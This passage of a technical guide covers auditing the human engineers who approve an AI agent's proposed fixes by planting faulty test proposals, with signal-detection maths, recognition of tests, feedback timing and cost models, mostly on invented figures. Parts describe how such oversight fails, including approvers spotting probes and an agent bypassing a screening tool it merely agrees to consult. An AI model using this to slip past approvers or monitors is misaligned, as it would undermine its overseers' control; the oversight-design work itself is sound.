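An engineer with an H of 80% has a z(H) of 0.842. Subtracting 0.45 leaves 0.39, which corresponds to an H of 65%. The table shows how an ideal approver with the invented engineer's d′ and costs would behave at several seeding rates if the agent itself produces one fault per 100 proposals.

| Probes per 100 proposals | Fault rate | H | F |
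|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 65% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 75% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3% | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 6% | 87% | 8.8% |

An approver who can't tell the probes from the agent's faults applies the same threshold to both, so the rarity effect doesn't make the 80% wrong while the probes continue. But it does make 80% a poor estimate for the months before and after the audit, and for similar teams without probes.

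A change in the seeding rate can also look like a change in vigilance. Suppose an engineer's threshold has risen, H has fallen to 60%, and the auditor responds to an alarm by planting five probes a week instead of two. If the engineer adjusts as an ideal approver would, the higher seeding rate alone would raise H to 71%. Wald's test, set to distinguish 80% from 60%, would then confirm the decline only about a third of the time, rather than 82% of the time. The auditor should therefore keep the seeding rate constant or measure the baseline at the rate used for the retest.

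People usually shift their criterion less than an ideal observer would. The rates reported by Evans and colleagues give a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, a rise of 0.44. With the laboratory d′ of 1.79, an ideal reader would have raised c by about 2.6 as the share of cancers fell from 50% to 1%. The radiologists made about a sixth of that shift, although they may have had good reason to shift less, because a miss in the clinic could harm someone. If the invented engineer also made a sixth of the ideal shift, H without probes would be about 78%, not 65%.

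One possible reason is that people follow a simpler rule. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. With a d′ of 2.49, an approver who followed that rule would raise the threshold by 0.31 when the probes stopped, rather than the ideal 0.45. The ideal approver also knows the fault rate, but an engineer has to guess it from a few faults a week.

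### When probes differ in kind or difficulty

People may not get better at finding one kind of fault when another kind becomes more common. Chen and Howe describe two of Wolfe's experiments from 2007 in which extra targets appeared often. In one, people looking for any tool found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. In the other, a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

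Probes can have the same selective effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. One version mixed 50 probes, which were extra displays with a T followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary displays. With the probes, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, people searched for both T and O, and the probes mainly improved detection of whichever letter appeared in them more often.

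Becker and colleagues attribute this to better guidance of attention, based on a third experiment that tracked people's eye movements. The probes steered people's search towards items that shared features with the frequently probed letter, but did not change how many items people inspected or their threshold for calling an item a target. If an auditor plants mostly one kind of fault, approvers may therefore get better at catching that kind while their hit rate on the others stays the same.

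Rare types can be very easy to miss. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in an airport-screening game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If both of the invented team's weekly probes were dangerous commands, dangerous commands would make up at least 2% of the queue, while every other class would be well below 1%.

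Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured this for an automated checker. In their system, a language model answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries, and the checker decides whether to show or withhold each answer. The checker combines fixed rules with another language model and makes its decisions without human involvement.

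Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The checker withheld every answer with a nonexistent table, a bad join between tables, a placeholder value or a wrong number. It withheld 70% to 90% of those with the other four kinds, such as a wrong time period or a partial answer. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had produced by itself.

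The checker also withheld 35.7% of the system's correct answers, so it was hardly better than chance at detecting real errors. If withholding an answer counts as rejecting it, the checker's d′ is about 0.2 for the system's own errors and 1.5 for the planted ones. Venkat and Anjali used another language model to label which answers were wrong, so the exact figures depend on those labels, but labelling mistakes seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

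The planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks. The system's own mistakes were more often valid queries that answered a slightly different question, and no item on the checklist described those well. An auditor could repeat this mistake by writing probes from the approvers' own review guidelines. People may handle unlisted faults better than software does, but a high H on probes drawn from the guidelines would not show that.

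### Bringing the estimate closer to real faults

One remedy is to build probes from past incidents. Evans and colleagues did something similar by including mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before a cancer was found. A set made up only of misses would be harder than average, so the auditor should also include faults that approvers caught. Past incidents still leave out faults that nobody has noticed, and they can become outdated when the agent changes.

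Another is to divide faults into classes and plant some of each. If the mix of probes does not match the mix of the agent's own faults, the auditor can correct the overall rate by weighting each class:

weighted H = sum over classes of (share of the agent's faults × H on probes of that class)

The next table uses invented classes and rates for the same team.

| Class of fault | Share of probes | Share of the agent's faults | H |
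|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | 50% | 20% | 95% |
| Wrong setting | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Missing step | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The plain hit rate on these probes is 80%, but the weighted rate is 0.20 × 95% + 0.30 × 75% + 0.50 × 50% = 66.5%. The weighted rate is less precise because it depends heavily on the class with the fewest probes. With 40 probes, its standard error is about 10 points, compared with about 6 for the plain rate. Planting the probes in the agent's own proportions would reduce the weighted rate's standard error to about 7 points.

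Weighting can't account for a class of faults that has no probes. If a fifth of the agent's faults belong to such a class, and the weighted H on the rest is 66.5%, the overall H could be anywhere from 53% to 73%. Weighting also doesn't correct for differences within a class. For example, a planted missing step may be more obvious than the steps the agent leaves out.

The hardest part is finding out the real mix of faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had this problem after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. He suggests dividing the number of natural errors found in each class by the catch rate for that class. If approvers have caught 38 dangerous commands, 45 wrong settings and 50 missing steps, dividing by the rates in the table gives estimates of 40, 60 and 100, which is the 20:30:50 mix. This method assumes that approvers catch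 natural and planted faults of the same class equally often, which is part of what the auditor wants to check. Litvak points out that it also fails for classes that nobody catches. Every AI system he tested missed the same seven planted errors, all of them omissions.

Varying the seeding rate tests directly for the rarity effect. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which the share of bags with a weapon rose and fell over 1,000 trials. People's thresholds followed it, while d′ stayed the same. An auditor could pause the probes and watch the rejection rate on ordinary proposals. For an ideal approver in the invented team, that rate would fall from 5.75% to 2.4%, which the auditor could detect with about 230 proposals. For an engineer who made only a sixth of the ideal shift, it would fall to 5.0%, and the auditor would need nearly 6,000 proposals, or more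 than seven weeks of the whole team's work. The pause has to be long enough for approvers to adjust, and it doesn't test whether the probes are too easy.

The remaining check compares H on probes with H on the agent's own faults, counting those that approvers rejected and those that they approved but that came to light in production. Over 20 weeks the invented team would see about 160 of the agent's own faults. If the true H on them were 65%, the engineers would reject 104 and approve 56. If half of the approved ones later caused a noticeable problem, the auditor would know of 28 misses and calculate an H of 104 / 132 = 79%. That is almost the same as the 80% on probes, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the engineers catch real faults about as often as planted ones.

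If someone checks every ordinary rejection, about 45 a week for the whole team, to see whether the proposal was really faulty, undiscovered misses can only make the calculated production catch rate too high. A production rate clearly below the rate on probes is then good evidence that the probes are too easy, but a similar rate proves little.

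## What happens to the estimate when approvers notice the probes?

Approvers may also do better on probes than on the agent's own faults because they recognise some of the probes as tests. An approver who knows that a proposal is a probe knows it is faulty and can reject it without finding the fault.

The recognition share, g, is the share of probes that the approver identifies as tests. If the approver rejects all of those and judges the rest like any other faulty proposal, the audit records:

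observed hit rate = g + (1 − g) × H

If g is 20%, an engineer in the invented team with an H of 80% appears to catch 84% of faults, and one with an H of 60% appears to catch 68%. A fall in H from 80% to 60% therefore looks like a fall of 16 points instead of 20, and detecting it from a known baseline takes about 39 probes instead of 29. At two probes a week, that adds five weeks for one engineer.

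A constant g reduces every observed miss rate by the same proportion, because the observed rate is (1 − g) × (1 − H). In this example, observed misses still double, from 16% to 32%. However, the CUSUM with an alarm at 8 points would need about 44 probes to signal the fall in H, instead of 23. False alarms would also become rarer, so the auditor could lower the alarm level to detect the fall somewhat sooner.

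A growing g is much more harmful. If g rises from 0 to 50% while H falls from 80% to 60%, the observed rate stays at 80% (0.50 + 0.50 × 60%), which hides the decline. A rise in g to one third hides a fall in H from 80% to 70%. If H stays at 80% while g grows to 50%, the observed rate climbs to 90%, so an unexplained improvement on probes should worry an auditor. An auditor who then replaces clumsy probes with convincing ones might see the rate drop from 90% to 80% and wrongly blame the engineers.

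### Correcting for recognition

Solving the equation for H gives the correction:

H = (observed hit rate − g) / (1 − g)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with s at 100% and f equal to g. The table shows how the corrected estimate depends on the g the auditor assumes.

| Assumed g | H if the observed rate is 84% | H if the observed rate is 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% |
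| 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 77% | 54% |
| 40% | 73% | 47% |

Near the true values, each point of error in g moves the corrected H by about (1 − H) / (1 − g) points. With g at 20%, that is a quarter of a point when H is 80% and half a point when H is 60%, so errors in g affect the estimate most for the weakest approvers. An auditor who doesn't update g can also misjudge how much H has changed. Suppose g doubles from 20% to 40% while H falls from 80% to 60%, and the auditor keeps using 20%. The second observed rate is 76%, which the auditor corrects to 70%, reporting a 10-point decline when the real one is 20 points.

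The correction also assumes that approvers are equally likely to recognise probes they would have caught and probes they would have missed. That is doubtful, because a person may have to read a proposal closely to notice that it is a test, and close reading also reveals the fault. The true H would be the observed 84% if engineers recognised only probes they would have rejected anyway, and 64% if they recognised only probes they would otherwise have missed. Unless the auditor assumes independence, knowing that g is 20% therefore shows only that H is between 64% and 84%.

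### How often people recognise tests

Riz à Porta and colleagues report that 24% of projected threat images in airport security contain artefacts, meaning visible signs that a computer inserted the threat. This is not a ready-made value for g, because it is a share of images and nobody in the study had to recognise a test. The researchers gave 51 screeners an hour of instruction on artefacts and had them rate 600 images that all contained a projected threat. An image counted towards the 24% if its average rating indicated an unlikely position (17% of images) or an artificial alignment (15%), and some images showed both.

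Other answers from the same screeners would give other values of g. They rated 14% of the images as artificial in general and 26% as unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An artefact or an unrealistic scenario was present in 34%. The hit rate on planted images at that airport was 88%. If screeners on duty recognised and rejected every image in a given group, the corrected rate would be 86% with a g of 14%, 84% with 24% and 82% with 34%. A busy screener may overlook many artefacts that a trained rater notices, so these rates are better read as a range of possibilities than as estimates.

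*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center makes up cases with known answers and submits them as if they came from the police. By the end of 2018, its analysts had completed 901 test cases. They already knew that 40 of these were tests, and they recognized 51 of the other 861, or 5.9%, as tests.

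The discovery rate varied between departments. Analysts discovered 31 of 284 drug cases (11%), 13 of 381 blood and urine cases (3%), 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons and 3 of 25 firearms cases (Wilson interval 4% to 30%). The true share could be higher, because these are only the discoveries that analysts reported, or lower, because some were probably lucky guesses. One examiner correctly identified a case as a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Analysts completed all the cases satisfactorily, whether or not they discovered them, so the results can't show whether recognition improved their work.

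Medical researchers send actors, called standardised patients, to doctors who do not know which patients are genuine. *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care* (Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors and other providers correctly suspect 5% or fewer of these visits in most studies. A systematic review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, found three reports with detection rates, all around 3%. In Tanzania, providers detected 5% of the visits in a study by King, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Detections were more common in rural places, where a stranger stands out.

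At 5%, recognition would hardly matter to an audit, because an H of 80% would appear as 81%. But rates can be far higher. In another trial, two actors each visited 56 family medicine residents, who detected 45 of 104 visits, or 43%. Residents scored substantially higher on the visits they detected, even when compared with their own undetected visits, so the difference did not arise only because better doctors noticed more actors. Each resident met only two actors, while an engineer in the invented team would see about 100 probes a year and have many more chances to learn what they look like.

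Crowd work, in which many people label data online for small payments, is closer to an approver's queue in this respect. Requesters hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify these questions collectively and then pay more attention to them, which makes them useless as checks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) traces such problems to small pools of questions, which workers see repeatedly and flag. Neither paper gives a recognition share, but the mechanism they describe would make g grow over time, and a growing g hides a decline.

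### What gives a probe away

The Houston discoveries are a useful guide to the clues an approver might pick up. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents.

| Clue | At the Houston laboratory | In an approval queue |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The handwriting on police forms was too neat | The explanation is tidier than the agent's usual ones |
| Timing | Several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together | Probes always arrive on Tuesday mornings |
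| Missing or wrong records | The custody record listed the department that runs the tests | The fix cites an alert that the monitoring system never raised |
| Reuse | An examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection | The same fault returns with a different server name |
| Talk between colleagues | Two analysts who worked close together had nearly identical results | Two engineers mention the same odd fix at lunch |

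The hardest clue to remove is probably the lack of matching telemetry, the measurements that servers send to a monitoring system. If a probe proposes clearing a full disk but the monitoring page shows the disk half empty, a careful engineer will reject the fix and may well guess that it is a probe. An engineer who never opens the page won't notice the mismatch. The probe therefore inflates the hit rate only for approvers who check, and the auditor learns little about whether they would have found the planted fault.

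A better probe starts from a real alert and the agent's real fix, and changes one detail. The Houston laboratory made a similar change after its analysts easily spotted drugs bought from a supplier. The staff who prepare the tests began using seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes marking bullets with ultraviolet ink so that staff can trace them without the examiner seeing a mark. An auditor also needs a hidden way to identify probes, such as a list kept outside the approval system, because an engineer could find a label inside the system.

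Even well-made probes will eventually be noticed if there are enough of them. If each has an independent chance e of giving itself away, then:

chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At the Houston rate of 5.9%, the chance that at least one probe has been noticed is 83% after one engineer has seen 29 probes, and 62% after one week in which the invented team sees 16. If e is 1%, the chance is only 25% after 29 probes but 88% after three months, when the team has seen 208. An audit that depends on secrecy is therefore unlikely to last long.

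Reusing a probe lets engineers who have seen it warn those who have not. Suppose eight engineers see the same probe in turn, and each has a 10% chance of warning everyone who has not yet seen it. The last engineer then has a 52% chance of having been warned, and the average across all eight is 29%. If two halves of the team swap sets of probes, any leak raises the hit rate only in the second period, where it can hide a decline. Houston's drug supervisors avoid giving similar tests to analysts who sit next to each other, which should reduce the risk without removing it.

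### Measuring the recognition share

The most direct way to find out which probes approvers recognised is to ask them. An auditor can add a button to the approval screen that lets an engineer mark a proposal as a suspected test. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, researchers asked pharmacists to phone in the date, time and drug dispensed whenever they suspected an actor, so that detected visits could be left out of the analysis. *Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache* used a written form for the same purpose. If approvers rejected every probe they recognised, leaving those probes out gives the same H as the correction formula. This method also relies on the same assumption of independence.

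If no approver reports a probe, that is only weak evidence that none noticed. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, the researchers took the detection rate to be zero because no doctor voiced suspicion of the actors, but a doctor who did suspect one had little reason to say so. Wiseman and colleagues recommend asking providers after the visits whether they suspected anyone. Researchers then check the details against the actual visits, which also identifies mistaken suspicions.

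Those mistakes have to enter the calculation. Let a be the share of probes that engineers mark as tests, and b the share of the agent's own faults that they mark. If b is also the chance that they mark a probe they have not really recognised, then:

g = (a − b) / (1 − b)

If engineers in the invented team marked 25% of probes and 6% of the agent's own faults as tests, g would be about 20%. The comparison has to use real faults because a sound proposal gives engineers little reason to suspect a test. In the invented queue, two of every three faults are probes, so an engineer who called every fault a test would be right 67% of the time without recognising any probes. Those guesses wouldn't inflate H, because the engineer would still have found the faults by reading.

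Incentives affect both shares. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each test they correctly identify and fines them $1 for a wrong claim. This encourages analysts to report the tests they notice. They also have to explain their reasons, which the laboratory uses to improve later tests. But Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the program. A button could make approvers hyperaware too, by reminding them of the audit at every decision.

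A separate panel avoids that problem. Engineers who do not work as approvers sort a shuffled set of probes and the agent's past faults into planted and real. Suppose they see 50 of each and label 60% of the probes and 40% of the real faults as planted. The formula gives a g of 33%, but with so few items the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 61%. If the observed hit rate is 84%, H could then be anywhere between 59% and 83%. The panel is therefore more useful for finding clues to remove than for correcting the hit rate precisely.

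A panel asked to spot probes may overestimate or underestimate how often approvers notice them. Panel members have been told to look for tests, so they notice more than people doing their job, but they can't pick up clues from timing or office talk. To check for leaks, an auditor can mix new probes with reused ones of equal difficulty. If approvers catch 80% of the new probes and 90% of the reused ones, and recognise none of the new ones, they recognise about half of the reused ones.

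### When a real fault looks like a test

Once approvers expect probes, they may mistake a real fault for a test. The immediate harm is small if they reject it, but an engineer who thinks "that was the audit again" may not report the problem, look for the same fault in earlier fixes or stop the agent from resubmitting it. At an H of 80%, the eight hypothetical engineers would reject about 333 of the agent's own faults in a year. If they dismissed 10% of those as tests, about 33 real faults would get no follow-up.

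It is worse if an engineer approves a suspected test because the system will stop it from taking effect anyway. If the guess is wrong, the fault goes live. Approvers therefore need a rule that they treat every proposal as real and decide on it as usual, even after pressing the button to mark it as a suspected test. The auditor can also receive all reports of rejected faults, remove those about probes and pass on the rest. Engineers then follow the same procedure every time, and nobody investigates an invented incident.

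### Announcing the audit or keeping it secret

Secrecy has a scientific advantage, because approvers who don't know about the audit can't try harder in response to it. Wiseman and colleagues note that asking providers for consent can change who takes part, and that people may behave differently if they think a visit is imminent. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* makes a similar case for not telling providers when visits will happen, since people tend to change their behaviour when observed and are unwilling to report their own undesirable behaviour.

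Trust is one reason for an announcement. *Simulation-based education* warns that clinicians may feel betrayed when they learn of an unannounced test, even if they agreed to such tests months earlier. Total secrecy would probably make approvers feel more betrayed, and the exposure figures suggest that they would find out. Some medical studies have obtained permission to proceed without individual consent, but Wiseman and colleagues point out that such studies report only combined results. An employer who tests eight named engineers, and may retrain one of them, has a stronger duty to tell them.

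Telling approvers about the probes need not reduce their cooperation much. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), 59 of 64 primary care providers volunteered for a program in which actors visited unannounced, posing as patients, and the providers then received feedback. The Houston analysts also know about their program, and their reports help improve it.

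The sensible compromise is to announce the audit, its purpose and the consequences of a poor result, but keep the timing and content of the probes secret. If the announcement makes approvers more careful with everything, the organisation benefits, but the auditor must measure the baseline after the announcement. The number of probes should also vary, because an engineer who knows there are exactly two a week can relax after finding both. Giving each slot in the queue a 2% chance of holding a probe prevents this, but leaves about 13% of weeks without any probes.

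### Immediate or delayed feedback

With immediate feedback, an approver sees a message after each probe that identifies it as a probe and shows whether the decision was right. An engineer who missed the fault can look at it again while the reasoning is fresh. The message also distinguishes tests from real faults, so it is clear that a rejection without a message needs a follow-up. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that frequent feedback on projected threats also motivates screeners.

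Openly marked test questions have also helped crowd workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept label quality higher than doing either alone, and that warnings and bonuses improved it further. This supports using visible tests for training, but not for measuring ordinary vigilance, because g is 100% when every test is marked.

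Delayed feedback protects the measurement. Each immediate message gives the approver a labelled example of a probe, and an engineer in the invented team would collect 40 in 20 weeks and start to see what they have in common. Feedback may also strengthen the effect of rarity on the approver's threshold. With monthly feedback, the auditor can discuss kinds of fault without identifying each probe, and can retire any probe that the discussion reveals. But an engineer may repeat a mistake for weeks, and may believe in the meantime that an approved probe repaired a server, so the auditor has to make sure that nobody relies on the supposed repair.

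An organisation that wants both training and measurement could use two sets of probes. Engineers would get immediate feedback on the training set and delayed feedback on the measurement set, and the auditor would calculate H from the measurement set only. The sets should not share faults or templates, or engineers will learn from the first to recognise the second. If the organisation can run only one set and mainly wants to detect a decline, delayed feedback seems the better choice, except for misses that reveal a dangerous misunderstanding.

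## How many probes are worth their cost?

More probes detect a decline in an approver's performance sooner, but each one costs money and uses some of the approver's attention. The best number depends on the price of a probe and how much harm an undetected decline does.

### What a probe costs

Most of the effort usually goes into building and checking the probes, because someone has to write a convincing fault and other reviewers have to agree that it is one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. If real reviewers disagree anywhere near as much, an auditor will have to throw away many drafts.

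A probe also takes the approver's time and delays any real fix behind it in the queue. If labour in the invented team costs $60 an hour, half an hour of building and checking a probe costs $30 and five minutes of review costs $5. The delay to real fixes might cost another $5, for a total of $40 per probe.

Lost trust is harder to quantify. The probes raise the fault rate that engineers see from 1% to 3%, so engineers may think the agent is worse than it is. They may also resent spending time on invented problems.

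The last cost is the harm done if an approved probe takes effect. Suppose an engineer approves 20% of probes, the safeguard that should stop approved probes fails once in 10,000 times, and each failure would do $1 million in damage. The expected harm is 0.20 × 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $20 per probe, which would raise the cost per probe from $40 to $60.

### Making probes inert

One way to prevent that harm is to change only what the approver sees, as Anthropic did in its trial. The agent proposes a sound fix, and the approval screen shows a faulty one in its place. The faulty command never exists in a form that a server could run. The sound fix goes ahead if the engineer approves, but a rejection stops it, so the system then has to resubmit it, preferably to a colleague who has not seen the probe. But software that can show one command and run another is a security risk, because an attacker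 who controlled it could get approval for any command.

The other way is to show the approver a complete faulty proposal and block it after approval. This works only if every approved action passes through the component that does the blocking. Turan similarly argues that an agent can bypass a screening tool it merely agrees to consult, unless it has no direct access to files, networks or deployment. A blocklist of probes is fragile because if it fails to load, every approved probe will run. It is safer to run only proposals with a valid signature, and never to sign a probe. The auditor can test the block with a harmless proposal, such as one that would create an empty file.

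During a severe incident, the person in charge needs a single switch that removes waiting probes from every queue, restores any replaced text and stops new probes. An engineer who is already reading a probe should get a message saying that it is one, even though this spoils the probe. The auditor should record withdrawn probes as missing, not as hits or misses. The audit will therefore have no data on how well people review during emergencies, when they may be most hurried.

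### A simple optimum

Let r be the number of probes that one engineer sees each week and k the cost of each. Declines in vigilance begin at a rate of a per week, each costs L per week until someone detects it, and the alarm takes m probes. Detection therefore takes m/r weeks, and the average weekly cost is:

weekly cost = k × r + a × L × m / r

Adding probes raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where the two slopes cancel, k = aLm/r², which gives:

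best r = √(a × L × m / k)

Suppose an engineer in the invented team has a decline about once every 50 weeks, so a is 0.02. A fall in H from 80% to 60% lets through one more of the agent's own faults every five weeks. If each fault costs $10,000, L is $2,000 a week. The rule of three misses in a row takes an average of 24 probes to detect that fall. With k at $40, the best r is √24, or about 4.9 probes a week. At that rate, probes cost about $196 a week and undetected declines cost the same, for a total of $392, and detection takes about five weeks. At the team's current two probes a week, the total is $560 a week and detection takes 12 weeks.

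Because of the square root, quadrupling L to $8,000 only doubles the best r, to 9.8. A fourfold error in L therefore leads an auditor to plant half or twice the best number of probes, which costs only 25% more than the minimum.

This is a simple version of a calculation from manufacturing. In 1956 Acheson Duncan worked out how to choose the sample size, the time between samples and the alarm limits of an X̄ chart, which tracks the average measurement of products from a production line. His aim was the highest average net income, not a conventional error rate. Singh and Khanday, in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, derive an approximate formula for the best interval between samples, h, from his cost function:

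h = √[(αT + b + cn) / (ηM × (1/P − 1/2))]

Here b + cn is the cost of a sample of n items, η is the rate at which the process goes wrong, and M is the hourly loss while it is wrong. P is the chance that a sample reveals the problem, so detection takes 1/P samples on average. The formula subtracts one half because the problem begins, on average, midway between two samples. Since r is 1/h, the formula has the same form as the audit's.

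The new term, αT, is the chance of a false alarm in each sample multiplied by the cost of investigating one. The three-miss rule gives a false alarm about every 155 probes. If each leads to 16 further probes, at $640, false alarms add about $4 to the cost of a probe and lower the best r from 4.9 to 4.7. Duncan's cost function also assumes that a new decline can't begin while the old one continues, which by itself would lower the best r to about 4.4. He left out the cost of repairing the process. An auditor can leave out the cost of retraining for a similar reason, because the organisation pays it about once per decline whatever r is.

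Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, applied this approach to pass-or-fail inspection in two iron foundries. The best design lowered the expected hourly cost from 204 to 175 rupees in one foundry and from 119 to 79 in the other, compared with checking 30 castings every hour against conventional limits. These savings are model estimates based partly on assumed inputs. But the best design changed little when the cost estimates were wrong, which is reassuring for an auditor who has to guess L.

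They also found that a process that goes wrong more often needs to be sampled more often. This bears on how often to repeat tests of human oversight, and whether to repeat them after system updates or staff changes, questions that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) leaves open. If an update to the agent doubled a to 0.04 for a few months, the best r would rise from 4.9 to 6.9.

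### When more probes mean more recognition

The formula treats m as fixed, but engineers who see more probes will probably recognise more of them. The next table assumes that each extra weekly probe adds 8 percentage points to the recognition share, g, and that engineers reject every probe they recognise. All the values are hypothetical, and the alarm is still three misses in a row.

| Probes a week | Weekly cost if g stays at 0 | g | Probes needed for an alarm | Weekly cost with recognition |
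|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 8% | 30 | $1,247 |
| 2 | $560 | 16% | 38 | $844 |
| 3 | $440 | 24% | 50 | $783 |
| 4 | $400 | 32% | 67 | $829 |
| 5 | $392 | 40% | 94 | $951 |
| 6 | $400 | 48% | 139 | $1,167 |

When engineers recognise some of the probes, the best number is three a week instead of five. Updating the formula with the new alarm figure makes matters worse. An auditor who plants five probes a week and finds that an alarm now takes 94 probes would calculate a new optimum of 9.7 a week. At that rate engineers would recognise 78% of the probes, and an alarm would take about 1,500 of them. If each weekly probe added only 4 points to g, the best number would be about four.

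*Markov Chain-based Cost-Optimal Control Charts for Healthcare Data* (2019) supports the same conclusion with a model of medical monitoring in which a planned measurement is more likely to succeed the longer it has been since the last one. As success became less likely at any given interval, the cheapest plan left longer gaps between measurements and triggered the alarm at a smaller deviation. An auditor can lower the alarm threshold in the same way.

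Nobody knows how fast g grows with r among approvers. Until an organisation has measured this, it seems wise to start with fewer probes than the simple optimum. The cost curve is flat, so a modest shortfall adds little cost, while too many probes can spoil the measurement.

### Getting more from each probe

Pooling saves the most money when the whole team declines together. Eight separate audits, each using 4.9 probes a week, cost about $3,135 a week in total. If all eight engineers always declined at the same time, the loss would be $16,000 a week. The best pooled rate would then be 13.9 probes a week for the whole team, which would cost $1,109. The saving disappears if engineers decline one at a time.

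Showing each probe to all eight engineers also saves money, because it spreads the $30 building cost and cuts the cost of each showing to about $14. The best weekly cost per engineer then falls from $392 to $230. But if engineers warn each other and g averages 29%, as in the earlier example of leaks, the best cost is about $362 and most of the saving is lost.

An auditor might also concentrate probes on dangerous faults. If approvers can lose vigilance for one class of fault and not another, each class needs its own probe rate r, proportional to the square root of its loss. Suppose dangerous commands account for $1,800 of the weekly loss and all other faults for $200. The best rates are then 4.6 probes a week for dangerous commands and 1.5 for other faults, so a ninefold difference in loss leads to a threefold difference in probes. Probing only for dangerous commands would be cheaper, but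 it would leave the other faults unmonitored and might improve approvers' attention only to dangerous commands.

The timing of probes matters too. In *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, Weiler (1952) considered whether to take small, frequent samples or larger, rarer ones, and gave a formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. An engineer who averages two probes a week could receive them steadily or in bursts of 29 every 14.5 weeks. If each burst has a 78.5% chance of revealing the decline, Duncan's reasoning gives an average detection time of 14.5 × (1/0.785 − 1/2) = 11 weeks. Steady probes monitored with a 10-point CUSUM have a similar false-alarm rate and take about 16 weeks to detect it.

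Bursts are therefore better on paper, but in practice they distort what they measure. With 29 probes in a week of 100 proposals, about 30% of the queue is faulty. An engineer whose H had fallen to 60% because of a higher threshold would catch about 90% of faults that week if they adjusted that threshold as an ideal approver would, and about 67% if they made only a sixth of that adjustment. So many faults would also look unlike the agent's usual work. A trickle is the better default for approvers who don't know when tests will come.

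A compromise is to plant more probes only when recent results look bad. *Economic design of dual-sampling-interval policies for X̄ charts* (1997) reports that control charts that switch between a long and a short sampling interval detect a shift sooner than charts with one fixed interval. *Economic-statistical design of an adaptive X̄ chart* also finds an advantage for adaptive sampling, but notes that it uses more resources. Unlike manufactured parts, approvers may behave differently when checked more often, so the higher probe rate needs its own baseline.

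Offline test sessions are the cheapest source of data. An engineer who reviews 29 faulty and 29 sound proposals at three minutes each takes just under three hours, which costs $174, or $6 per fault. Building the test adds about $4 per fault if all eight engineers take it at once. The test proposals can't take effect or delay real fixes, and the auditor also gets clean controls.

But everyone in an offline session knows it is a test, so the result shows how well engineers can find faults, not how well they do in ordinary work. The radiologists who missed 12% of cancers in a laboratory had missed 30% in the clinic. An offline session can reveal a gap in knowledge, but an engineer who normally approves a quarter of fixes unread would probably read every one there. It makes sense to use offline sessions to measure skill and save covert probes for measuring vigilance, which can be observed only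 during ordinary work.

### Do probes overload approvers?

Turan also models what happens when a reviewer gets more requests than they can handle. Software scores each of the 125 actions for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After C reviews, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

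reliability = the larger of 0.20 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

| Reviewer's capacity, C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer is less safe in all three cases. However, the reviewers are simulated, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability. The model gives a reason to measure fatigue, but it doesn't show how quickly fatigue sets in.

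Suppose an approver reviews 50 proposals a day and has a C of 25. By this formula, their average reliability over the day is about 87%. One extra probe a day would lower it by less than a percentage point, while removing ten routine requests would raise it to 94%. If approvers are overloaded, the auditor should worry less about the probes than about the rest of the queue.

### When to spend the money elsewhere

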